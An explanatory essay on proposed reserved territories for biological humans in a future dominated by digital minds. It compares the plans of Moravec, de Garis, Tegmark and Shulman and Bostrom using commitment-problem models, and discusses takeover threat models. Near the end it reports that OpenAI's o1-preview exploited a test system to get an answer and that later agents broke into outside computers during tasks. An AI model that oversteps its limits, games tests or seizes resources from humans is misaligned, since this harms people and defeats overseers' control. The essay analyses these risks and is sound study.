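# Reserved territories for biological humans and their historical precedents

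## What would a reserved territory for biological humans be?

A human reserve is a territory set aside for people with human bodies and brains, and wholly or partly closed to digital minds or their industry. The idea comes from writers on the long-run future of AI, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expect machine intelligence to outgrow humanity and spread through space. Some would reserve a zone on Earth for people, while others would reserve the whole planet or the Solar System. No such territory exists, but stronger powers have often set land aside for weaker peoples, client rulers and wildlife. The history of those lands is the closest thing to evidence of how a human reserve would fare.

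### Biological humans and digital minds

A biological human is a person living in a human body with a human brain. People with medical enhancements, such as an artificial heart or an electrode in the brain, still count. A digital mind runs on computer hardware, whether engineers designed it as an AI or copied it from a human brain. An upload is a digital mind copied from one particular person's brain. Uploads are a difficult case for any reserve because an upload might remember growing up on land it is no longer allowed to enter.

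*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) uses "digital mind" more narrowly, only for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The case for a human reserve does not depend on whether machines have such experience, because machines without it could still compete for land. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, mostly digital-minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, and 20% that one will have been created by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Asked to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, respondents expected digital minds to have a collective capacity for welfare equal to that of a billion humans within five years of its creation. Caviola and Saad warn that their recruiting probably favoured people who find digital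 minds plausible or important, so the figures reflect the views of a small field and should not carry much weight as probabilities.

The argument that digital minds would come to outnumber humans starts from the fact that they can be copied. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that anyone with enough hardware can duplicate software exactly and quickly, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware for as long as the minds running on it earn more than it costs. Humans take nine months to produce a baby and many more years to produce a worker, whereas a copied mind starts out fully formed. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. The same growth could push wages down until they barely cover the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs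 to survive.

Upkeep and speed widen the gap. Housing and transport cost more than computing and virtual goods, and a digital mind doesn't need clean air or mild weather, so a given budget would probably buy far more years of digital life than of human life. In a hypothetical example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one. They also note that processors cycle millions of times faster than neurons fire, and infer that a humanlike digital mind could think at least thousands of times faster than a person, given the hardware. This argument is weaker than the one about upkeep, because clock rates are a poor guide to how much computation a mind needs, and every increase in speed requires more hardware.

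If the argument is even roughly right, sharing one economy and one state would go badly for humans even if everyone followed the rules. An equal basic income for every mind would fall towards a digital mind's subsistence level, which is below a human's, and equal votes would give the digital majority control of taxation and property law. Shulman and Bostrom therefore compare three divisions of the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to digital minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because total resources would be so much larger than today's. They do not propose a territory, but a human reserve would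 be one way to provide such a share, in land and sunlight that can feed people whatever happens to wages. They think dividing the resources is easier than finding an arrangement that stably prevents either side from trampling the other afterwards.

### Five questions about any reserve

The phrase "Earth for humans" does not specify what land and sunlight the reserve includes, who may live there, who governs it, who enforces the boundary, or who can change the terms.

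The terms of a reserved territory would need to cover sunlight separately from land, because title to the ground does not automatically include the light that falls on it. A neighbour with large enough structures in space could darken the territory without entering it. The shape of the boundary also matters. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies political scientists' theories of war to AI, discusses the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that shorelines make good limits in a conflict. Crossing water is unmistakable, while any advance inland is a matter of degree. By the same reasoning, a whole planet should have a clearer boundary than a province, because it is surrounded by empty space.

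Residence rules must cover uploads and any AI systems the residents want to keep, for example in their hospitals. The residents, an outside power or both may govern the territory. The guarantor, the stronger party whose promise or restraint keeps the territory in existence, is normally responsible for enforcement. Occasionally an outside guarantor is also involved, a third party able to penalize the stronger party for breaking its promise. The stronger party may be free to rewrite the terms alone, or the residents may be protected by entrenchment, a legal rule that nobody can change the guarantee without the consent of those it protects.

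The answers separate five older arrangements that writers tend to confuse. A reservation is land that an Indigenous people keeps, usually after losing much more, and partly governs under the final authority of the surrounding state. A homeland, in the South African sense, is land to which a state assigns an ethnic group so that it can deny the group's members rights everywhere else. An autonomous region is a part of a state that has its own government for certain matters and is usually open to any citizen. A protectorate keeps its local ruler, but a stronger power controls its defence and foreign relations. A nature reserve protects species or landscapes, which take no part in running it.

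These arrangements differ most in who governs and much less in enforcement, since the power best placed to take the land is usually also the one guarding it. A human reserve could borrow from any of them. Shulman and Bostrom defend special protection for humans by comparing it to what societies already do for the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. These groups would have very different means of resisting if the protection lapsed, since pensioners, unlike rhinos, can vote.

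### The commitment problem

A commitment problem is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the promisor will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Even if a stronger party makes its promise in good faith, the weaker party may be right not to rely on it. The political scientist James Fearon established the idea in the theory of war with *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting is costly, so for any war there should be some peaceful settlement that both sides would have preferred. Fearon argues that one reason wars still happen is that the sides cannot trust each other to uphold the settlement, because no authority stands above them to enforce it.

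In his model of a shift in power, a rising state and a declining state divide a stake of size 1 in every period, forever. The rising state makes a demand, the declining state accepts or fights, and the winner of a war decides the division from then on. Suppose, for illustration, that the rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war today and an 80% chance from the next period onwards. Each period of delay reduces the value of a payoff by a tenth, and each side loses the equivalent of one period's whole stake if they fight. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side and a war today would be worth 4, so both prefer the split.

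The split does not survive the change in power. From the second period the rising state can demand 90% of the stake, because a war would by then leave the declining state no better off than the remaining tenth. Even if the declining state received everything in the first period, its total from keeping the peace would come to 1.9. It does better to fight at once, for 4. In general, the declining state attacks when

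δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, δ is the weight on the next period's payoff relative to this one's, and c is the declining state's cost of war. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.22 and the right side 0.01.

The two states in the model understand each other's motives perfectly, and neither is malicious. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, and Fearon stresses that it need not fear an invasion at all. Territory makes the problem worse when the land is a source of power. His example is the Winter War of 1939, which followed Finland's refusal to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop at the islands, and Fearon says this distrust may have led or contributed to the war.

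The demand for 90% is more relevant to a reserve than the war is. Once the rising state is strong enough, it can gain more without conquest because the weaker side will give in to its demands. A reserve can similarly suffer encroachment, the gradual loss of its land, resources or powers without formal abolition. Fearon notes that war over strategic land requires even the smallest feasible transfer to change the odds of victory sharply. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, likewise finds large, rapid shifts in power behind several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately. This suggests that a slow decline should produce fewer wars and a longer series of concessions.

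Goldstein applies the argument to AI and humanity. He expects AI systems to gain power as developers add data and computing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster still once AI systems improve their successors. Humans could then have little confidence that a bargain made today would hold. His analysis covers AI systems of broadly human-level power. He says bargaining models do not apply far beyond that range because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, just as people do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an ant-hill. Most proposals for a human reserve concern that more unequal case, where a simpler calculation is enough.

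### How long a promise might hold: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. It leaves out the weaker side's choices and asks only when keeping the promise stops paying for the stronger side. Let the gain from seizing the territory start at V and grow at a rate g, and let the cost of seizing it start at C and fall at a rate d, both compounding continuously. After t years the gain is V·e^(gt) and the cost is C·e^(−dt). The promise holds while the cost is higher. The two meet, and the promise fails, after

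t = ln(C/V) / (g + d) years.

If C = 1,000V, g = 5% a year and d = 2% a year, a seizure would at first cost a thousand times what it would yield. It would break even after ln(1,000)/0.07, or about 99 years, when the gain has risen to roughly 139V and the cost has fallen to the same figure.

The growth rates affect how long the promise lasts much more than the starting ratio does, because the ratio enters only through its logarithm. Raising the initial cost to a million times the gain only doubles the promise's duration, to 197 years. With the original cost and no growth in the territory's value, the promise lasts 345 years. If the value and the cost of seizure both fall by 2% a year, the ratio between them stays constant and the promise never fails.

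The example depends mainly on the assumption that the territory's value to the stronger party keeps rising. Whether Earth's value to digital minds would rise is an open question. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may not attach much utility to territory or physical resources, but he also argues that more resources make almost any goal easier to reach.

The other assumptions are strong too. One is that the rates stay constant, though a sudden jump in the stronger party's capabilities would bring the date forward. Another is that the weaker party neither arms itself nor trades away part of the land to save the rest. The stronger party is also assumed to act as one body and to care only about what it gains and loses, not about the residents or the law as such. Even under these assumptions, 99 years is only the earliest point at which the stronger party would gain more than it lost by seizing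 the land. A patient power might wait for the gain to grow further.

An outside guarantor would add a penalty for seizure. If the gain from seizure grows without limit, it will eventually exceed any fixed penalty, so a fixed penalty only delays the date when seizure becomes profitable. A penalty that starts above the gain and grows at least as fast would keep seizure unprofitable indefinitely, but only a third party whose power kept pace with the stronger side's could keep imposing it. Deterrence also requires continual spending, and Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight when the long-term expense of deterring an attack exceeds the expected losses from trying to eliminate the threat.

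## Who has proposed reserving Earth or other zones for humans?

Moravec's plan, the most detailed early one, began as an answer to unemployment. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots of roughly human competence between 2030 and 2040. Robots would then do nearly all productive work, and money would accumulate in the industries that owned them, because robots buy almost nothing and the workers they replaced would have little to spend. He proposed taxing the robot companies and paying out the proceeds as pensions, a word he chose because he was describing the retirement of the whole human race. The retirement age would fall until it reached birth.

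### Moravec's human Earth

The reserve is a by-product of these taxes. Voters would tax large or dangerous facilities on Earth heavily, while customers on Earth would keep demanding new products that required huge research projects. Companies would therefore move their research to asteroids and small moons, where a "seed" colony could build itself up from local material and sunlight and transmit its designs home. The Moon might be off limits, at least to any enterprise that changed its appearance. Plenty of machines would stay on Earth, including household robots and factories in places too hot, dry or poisonous for people to want. Moravec wanted to keep freely growing superintelligence off the planet but did not object to machines as such.

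He applied the same limit to people. Residents could improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within "broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted to go further, such as by converting to a robot body, would have to renounce legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the subsidized income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to set up a homestead in space, and complete freedom once there. The rule was a compromise between leaving transformed humans without legal restraints, which might lead them to trample the planet by accident, and banning transformation entirely, which would drive people to do it in secret. Moravec also allowed for a person to do both, with one copy emigrating and another, psychologically altered to prefer staying, remaining on Earth.

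Only humans would vote. Moravec expected large countries to matter less and small "tribes" to matter more, with each tribe taxing the corporations and sharing out the proceeds. A tribe that taxed too heavily would lose its companies to others, so residents would be competing with each other for the income they all lived on. He also expected companies to model human psychology so well that they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers", which is hard to reconcile with a plan that leaves final authority with human voters.

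Enforcement would depend on laws built into the companies' minds, an elaborate version of the novelist Isaac Asimov's "Laws of Robotics" that included human rights and anti-trust rules. A company made this way would have no desire to cheat. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against any that went rogue, by refusing them services or by using force, and voters might extend these clauses into a planetary defence against threats from space. The corporate system, as programmed by human voters, would therefore be the only guarantor. Voters could amend the rules on Earth, but their influence would fade with distance. Moravec coined the word "Exes" for the ex-humans and orphaned company divisions living in space. The ex-humans would be under no law, and the former companies would gradually rewrite theirs.

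Moravec offered Gulf oil states such as Kuwait as a working example of a society that lives on other people's labour, and he thought only poorer neighbours threatened their stability. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, three years before he published, and Kuwait recovered its independence because a foreign coalition fought for it. The neighbours of Moravec's Earth would be richer and faster-growing than Earth, which would have to rely on the police clauses for the protection that the coalition gave Kuwait.

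### Moravec's own doubts

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Platt told Moravec that the police clauses were a second set of rules for companies that had broken the first, and that the system looked fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the corporate laws that controlled them, and he expected this to occupy the best minds of the 21st century.

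In the failure he described, a company on Earth goes bankrupt, its research division in space carries on unsupervised, and the result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines compete until they have used up the matter and sunlight around them, and the region they occupy spreads towards Earth. Because nothing restrains them, they soon outstrip the machines on Earth, and eventually they want the planet as well. Moravec told Platt that he did not expect humanity to survive this for long, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". Both rates in the earlier illustration work against the residents here, because Earth's matter becomes more valuable as other matter runs out and also becomes easier to seize.

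In 1993, Moravec had offered some hope that Exes would behave decently, because they would live a very long time, remember billions of past dealings and so benefit greatly from a good reputation. But concern for reputation protects those others want to trade with, and pensioners on Earth would have little to offer. Moravec also expected the Exes' basic principles to evolve by natural selection, which would favour the principles that spread best.

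The possible loss of Earth did not trouble Moravec much. He regarded robots as humanity's children, and he thought later machines would take a historical interest in their origins and could easily simulate all of human society. A simulation would not replace the reserve for anyone who wants biological humans to go on living somewhere. Moravec told Platt that his projection was at least 50% probable. That estimate deserves some discounting, because his 1993 timetable had general-purpose robots entering factories, offices and some homes between 2000 and 2010, but the bankruptcy problem does not depend on when the robots arrive.

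### Leaving Earth to avoid a war

Hugo de Garis, who directed an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, expected a much more violent separation. In *The Artilect War*, the conflict is over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. He estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ bit operations a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, signalling up to ten times a second. A computer the size of an asteroid might perform 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as many. These are raw switching rates, and de Garis accepts that such a machine would be intelligent only if its builders also learned how brains organize their circuits.

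De Garis divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who want to stop them, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. In his scenario, Terrans fear that artilects would come to see humans as pests. Because it will be too late to fight once artilects exist, they plan to seize a future world government and kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs first. Fearon's declining state reasons the same way, attacking because it cannot trust the peace it would have to accept later. De Garis forecasts billions of deaths, partly by extending a trend from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars. Three data points are far too few to support that forecast, but the Terrans would have the same incentive to strike early even if it were wrong.

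A separation could remove the reason for war, but accounts of de Garis's views differ over how it would happen. In his own paper, the best that Terran politicians can hope for is that the artilects ignore humans and "leave the planet in search of bigger things". The Fandom wiki article *Hugo de Garis* describes leaving Earth to the Terrans as the eventual aim of Cosmism. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarizes an interview in which de Garis described a grimmer sequence, where Cosmists flee into space to build their artilects, Terrans pursue them to destroy the project, and the Cosmists arm themselves as fast as they can. Finney contrasts this with Moravec's expectation that the machines would leave Earth alone for a time while their abilities matured.

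In de Garis's scenario, the humans might be the ones to attack, a possibility Moravec largely passes over. A border around Earth does little to reassure people who fear what others are building beyond it. The residents of a reserve would therefore need to promise to leave the machines alone, and they would find that promise hard to keep while they doubted that the machines would keep theirs. Votes at de Garis's talks suggest how divided the residents might be. When he asks audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, the split is usually between 60/40 and 40/60, though people who attend such talks are hardly a representative sample.

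*Cosmists and Terrans in space*, a 2025 Mindplex essay by a self-described Cosmist, describes a peaceful outcome in which most artilects eventually move to the stars and leave the whole Solar System to "organic humans 1.0". The artilects keep a kind of embassy there for people who later decide to join them as uploads, and those who go can still live in human-like bodies. Unlike Moravec's emigrants, who lose their place on Earth if they change, these people leave by invitation.

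The difficulty is that artilects would later have to give up places they had built and occupied, because the writer wants biological and AI colonists to settle the Solar System together for the rest of this century. He gives no reason for artilects to leave beyond the attraction of the stars. He takes comfort from the author Howard Bloom's comparison of humans living under AI to the bacteria in the human gut. Gut bacteria have a secure home because their hosts need them to digest food, but the writer does not identify a comparable service that humans would perform for artilects. He is also less worried than a Terran would be, because he thinks humanity's AI "mind children" would ensure the survival of the human race whatever happened to biological people.

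### Human zones on a shared planet

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a scenario in which Earth is divided into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. He calls it a libertarian utopia and presents it as one of twelve scenarios for readers to compare, without recommending it. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes it as peaceful coexistence "thanks to property rights". The machine zones contain factories and computers but no biological life. In the mixed zones, humans live among robots, uploads and cyborgs. The human-only zones ban machines with general intelligence at or above the human level and "technologically enhanced biological organisms". Tegmark elsewhere counts spectacles and pacemakers as technological enhancements, so the ban on enhanced organisms would need a threshold, which he does not give.

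The human-only zones began when groups of people banded together and forbade the sale of land there to non-humans. The zones are guaranteed by the superintelligent AIs that own most of the machine zones. Nobody else can challenge these AIs' power, and the only rule they have agreed on is to protect private property, including that of humans. Residents of the human-only zones live more comfortably than most people today, in an economy that has little to do with the machines'. In the mixed zones, land is the only thing machines want to buy from humans, and it is extremely expensive. Most owners there have sold a small part of their land for an income that is supposed to support them and their descendants forever. The prices indicate how much pressure the neighboring human-only zones would face, and the income, like the protection of property, depends on the stronger party keeping its promise.

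Tegmark doubts that any of this would last. The AIs might merge, or the smartest might take over, leaving no other powerful party to defend the agreement on property. He also sees no obvious reason why machines that do all human work better and more cheaply would respect human titles to land. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has speculated that AIs would protect humans out of respect for their makers. Tegmark replies that people owe their existence to their DNA and still thwart its goals by using birth control.

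Encroachment could also happen without anyone breaking the rules. Superintelligent buyers could persuade residents to campaign for the right to sell, and even a committed opponent of technology might sell some land to save a sick child. Entrenchment would help little, because it requires the residents' consent and they would be giving it. Falling birth rates are another danger, and Tegmark thinks they could drive humans extinct in a few thousand years. A rough calculation supports him. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the one before, eight billion people would shrink to one in about 56 generations, or some 1,700 years at 30 years per generation.

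Tegmark points out that people in the human and mixed zones could still suffer violence, squalor or indentured servitude, because the AIs enforce only property rights and do not otherwise protect residents from one another.

In his "benevolent dictator" scenario, a single AI rules Earth and divides it into sectors to suit different tastes, including religious sectors, a wildlife sector and a traditional one where people grow their own food. Each sector has local rules, but the AI also imposes universal ones, such as a ban on making weapons or a rival superintelligence, and it carries out every punishment itself. The sectors are pleasant to live in, but people have no way to replace the AI as ruler.

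The "zookeeper" scenario is bleaker. An all-powerful AI keeps some humans as a curiosity, much as people keep pandas, using very few of its resources. Tegmark adds that people design zoos for the happiness of humans rather than pandas, so the residents should not expect very fulfilling lives. A well-meant guarantee could have the same result. In one version, designers build a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, and it confines them to a giant complex, where it feeds them and keeps them entertained with virtual reality and recreational drugs. The designers specified how many people to protect and how they should feel, but gave them no right to land or self-government.

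### A refuge and a share

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a post on an online forum, proposes a commitment to shelter everyone now alive by walling off Earth or the Solar System and reserving it for humans forever. The commitment is meant to help even before the reserve exists, by letting people decide what should fill the universe without fearing for their lives. The author expects people to face that decision if efforts to make AI safe succeed. They might choose biological humans much like those alive today, or something stranger, such as digital humans or posthumans. If a virtual life is worth as much as a physical one and takes fewer resources to support, and if a universe with more good lives is better, the virtual future could be thousands or millions of times better than the biological one. People are unlikely to consider that option fairly if they think choosing it would mean their own deaths.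 The author estimates that the accessible universe could contain a septillion (10²⁴) star systems, so sparing one would be a tiny sacrifice.

The promise works only if people believe it now, long before anyone can test it, because those who doubt it will still judge the future out of fear. The post does not specify who would govern the refuge, guard it or have the power to revoke the commitment. It is also unclear about who could live there. A promise to everyone now alive is narrower than a promise to reserve land for humans forever, and it could expire with no provision for children born later.

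Even someone certain of living safely on Earth might prefer a human universe because they think human life is valuable enough to spread among the stars. A refuge would not satisfy that preference. One reply to the post distinguishes letting humanity live from leaving it in control of the future. An AI with only a little kindness towards humans might give them the refuge and keep everything else.

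Other replies discuss giving each person a say over a share of the universe. One objection is that if 0.1% of people wanted something that 95% strongly opposed, such as torturing copies of a hated politician, they could do it within their own share. A self-governing reserve would raise the same problem, and an outside power could prevent such abuses only if it had some authority to intervene.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that would give digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, without reserving any particular place for humans. Humans might take their share as land, energy or income. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output would be far more light than falls on Earth. A percentage share would also grow with the economy, unlike a planet. But whoever controls the other 99.99% may also control the accounts and could understate the human share, whereas people living on a piece of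 land would probably notice if someone took it. Shulman and Bostrom think the compromise would appeal to people who are unsure which moral view is right or which side will end up stronger, since they would give up some chance of taking everything in exchange for less risk of getting nothing.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest keeping the bargain in force by creating a large majority of digital minds that have very good lives, want to uphold it, and would design their successors to want the same. The guarantee would then depend on what the stronger party wants, as it does with Moravec's companies. Moravec expected few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Shulman and Bostrom see an ethical problem in building minds to consent. They suggest asking how people would view similar proposals to shape the preferences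 of human children. Parents already teach their children values, but engineering specific dispositions into a child's genes would be much more controversial.

Universe Today's *Most of the Solar System Should be a Protected Wilderness* describes a space governance proposal to open an eighth of the Solar System to mining and protect the rest, without giving the protected part to anyone. The aim is to limit exploitation, so the boundary would apply to human miners as well as machines. Once an economy has used an eighth of the Solar System's resources, there would be little time left to stop. Three more doublings would use them all, which would take about 42 years at 5% annual growth.

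### In fiction

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) is set about a thousand years from now, when biological "fleshers" live on Earth, most digital minds live in computer-run cities called polises, and others inhabit robot bodies in space. The digital societies largely leave the fleshers alone. When colliding neutron stars threaten Earth with a burst of radiation, digital visitors come to warn the fleshers and offer to upload them, but some fleshers distrust them. The fleshers' independence doesn't protect them from the radiation, which devastates life on Earth, and distrust makes it harder for them to accept help. Tegmark takes a different danger from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), in which AI makes most Americans unemployable and they end up in robot-run welfare housing. They are fed, healthy and safe, but contraceptives in the water stop them from having children, and the population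 dies out.

### The proposals compared

Most of the proposals are clearer about land and residents than about who could change the terms.

| Proposal | Land | Residents | Government | Enforcement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Earth, perhaps with limits on using the Moon | Humans within biological limits, plus robots bound by corporate law | Human voters in small "tribes" | Laws built into companies, including police clauses | Human voters on Earth; machines in space can rewrite their own laws |
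| de Garis | Earth, if the artilects leave | Terrans | A world government under Terran control | Terran weapons | No agreed terms |
| Tegmark: libertarian utopia | Human-only zones on Earth | Humans without technological enhancements | Local bans on land sales, under a general law of property | Agreement among superintelligent AIs | Residents could permit land sales; the AIs could abandon the agreement |
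| Tegmark: zookeeper | An enclosure of the AI's choosing | Some humans | The AI | The AI | The AI alone |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Earth or the Solar System | Everyone now alive; later generations unclear | Unspecified | A wall with no named guard | Supposedly permanent, with no mechanism |
| Shulman and Bostrom | None; 0.01% of resources | Humans, as holders of the share | Unspecified | A digital majority that wants to uphold the bargain | Depends on the values of later digital minds |
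| Mindplex | The Solar System | Organic humans, with an artilect embassy | Unspecified | None; the artilects leave by choice | Unspecified |

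## Would a digital civilization spare Earth because it costs so little?

One argument that a digital civilization would leave Earth alone is that space is large. The Sun gives off far more energy than reaches Earth, and the rest of the Solar System holds plenty of matter, so machines could leave the planet to humans and lose almost nothing. In his 2024 reply, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes this argument to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He accepts that machines would lose very little by sparing Earth but denies that this makes them likely to do so.

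### Earth's share of the sunlight

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius r and area πr². By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d².

Earth has a radius of 6.37 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts reach Earth. The 0.01% share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would be about 220,000 times larger than the share Earth intercepts.

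Human bodies need much less. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the requirement at 100 watts a person, or 800 billion watts for eight billion people, which is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. But this covers only the energy that bodies use. Growing their food would take much more sunlight, because crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them. Keeping the planet's forests, oceans and weather as they are would take nearly all the sunlight Earth receives.

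A Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors around a star, would capture nearly all the star's light. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) notes that the physicist Freeman Dyson credited the idea to the novelist Olaf Stapledon. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless it beams some out in another form such as radio waves. Collectors between Earth and the Sun would therefore replace daylight with mostly infrared radiation, which plants cannot live on.

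Earth would also freeze if the collectors sent their heat elsewhere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects the living world to freeze. The book's website warns instead that infrared from the collectors would cook Earth unless the builders aimed it carefully. Farming would fail in either case.

A gap for sunlight is possible but would need upkeep. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. One at half Earth's distance from the Sun completes an orbit in about 129 days. A fixed hole in the swarm would therefore drift out of line with Earth, so each collector would have to turn aside as it passed in front of the planet. A civilization with a Dyson sphere would have to keep doing this to spare Earth, and whoever kept the gap open could also close it.

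### Forty-four doublings

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun's output is 1.9 × 10¹³ times as much, so energy use would have to double about 44 times before a civilization needed all of the Sun's light. That would take roughly a thousand years at 3% growth a year, or about 44 years if machines that build more machines doubled their energy use every year.

Earth could become uninhabitable much sooner. Energy used on a planet ends up as heat, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explains that bringing in power from space would warm the planet further. Nine doublings would raise energy use to about 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 8.5% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs. If all of it came from sources other than the sunlight Earth normally receives, the planet would warm by about 5°C, before counting feedback from ice or clouds. This follows because the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth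 power of its temperature.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, reaches a similar conclusion in a reply to Soares. He considers climate damage from rapid industrialization a much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. A promise of sunlight would not reduce that danger, but Moravec's plan to push industry off the planet would.

### A small cost is still a cost

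Yudkowsky compares leaving Earth its sunlight to a gift of money from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77.18. Arnault could give that much to a stranger, but being able to afford it gives him no reason to. He would spend $77 on something he wanted, as would many people with far less money.

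Some readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Another suggested imagining that Arnault takes over a small company that earned its founder $77 a year, builds it into a giant, and then hears the founder ask for the $77 back as a pension. Most people would expect him to agree. These objections make human survival seem more likely by supplying a motive, such as charity or gratitude, but they don't show that the size of space would be enough without one.

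If a digital civilization has some wish to spare Earth, its size can affect whether it does, depending on how it values additional resources. If it values energy in proportion to the amount, giving up Earth's sunlight is the same loss whether it owns one star or a billion. If extra energy matters less the more it has, as extra money does to most people, the loss matters less as the civilization grows, and a slight wish to spare Earth could be enough. Without any such wish, even a large civilization has no reason to accept the loss.

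Yudkowsky's argument also needs a reason why an AI would want all the sunlight rather than just a few power stations. He argues that training AI systems on hard problems makes them persistent, and that companies will keep replacing easygoing systems with more profitable ones. He adds that even a lazy AI might find it convenient to build a successor that isn't lazy.

His example was OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that was supposed to break into a computer during a security test. When the target failed to start, the model found an opening in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that revealed the answer. Later AI agents have gone much further past their limits, even breaking into outside organizations' computers while pursuing assigned tasks. This behaviour is good evidence that capable systems may not respect boundaries, but weaker evidence that they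 would want unlimited energy. The argument about competition matters more for a reserve, because a thousand contented AIs would protect Earth from one that kept expanding only if they were willing to stop it.

### Why trade does not protect land

Humans might hope to trade their labor to the machines for sunlight. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each batch. If both countries want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia must work 26 hours without trade and Sylvania 50. If they trade 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

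The gain from trade may still be too small to live on, as *on comparative advantage and agi* points out. Ricardo's result also assumes that each party can refuse to trade and live on what it has. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that this assumption fails when the stronger party can take what it wants.

Suppose the sunlight on a field feeds a farmer whose work is worth one unit to the machines, but the machines could use the same light to produce 100 units. They would gain far more by taking the field than by trading with the farmer. Yudkowsky compares this to the situation of Native Americans, whose land could be worth more to Europeans than their labour.

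*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes the common assumption that the powerful never need to trade with the weak because they can take whatever they like. One reader of Yudkowsky lists three drawbacks of taking: an attacker would have to overcome human resistance, break laws that also protect other AIs, and damage its own reputation. The same reader notes that the atoms in a human body are worth very little when other matter is plentiful. These are good reasons for restraint while humans can still resist and AIs depend on shared laws. They would weaken as resistance became easier to overcome, and they are stronger reasons to spare human bodies than to spare land, which is worth more.

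### Early use of Earth and the cost of delay

The size of the Solar System matters less at the beginning, when the machines are still on Earth and its materials are the closest. The website If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn Earth's matter into space probes. Soares adds that it could burn living things for fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that a square metre of the living world holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all of it would give the AI only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight. He also gives a more serious reason for an early attack, which is that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and the first might prefer to remove them before they did.

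Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, expects machines to avoid Earth because they do best in a cold vacuum and "abhor" water. That may be true of a mature industry in space, though computers are hard to cool in a vacuum, where heat can leave only as radiation. The argument applies less to the first factories, which would need the power stations, mines and materials already on Earth.

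A patient AI would also have a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe permanently puts more galaxies out of reach the longer a civilization waits. By one rough estimate, it loses a ten-billionth of everything within reach for each year it delays. With some four billion reachable galaxies, that is 0.4 of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. Together, those stars would emit about 10²⁰ times as much light as Earth receives from the Sun. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity might find this loss unacceptable, while one with strongly diminishing returns might consider it negligible.

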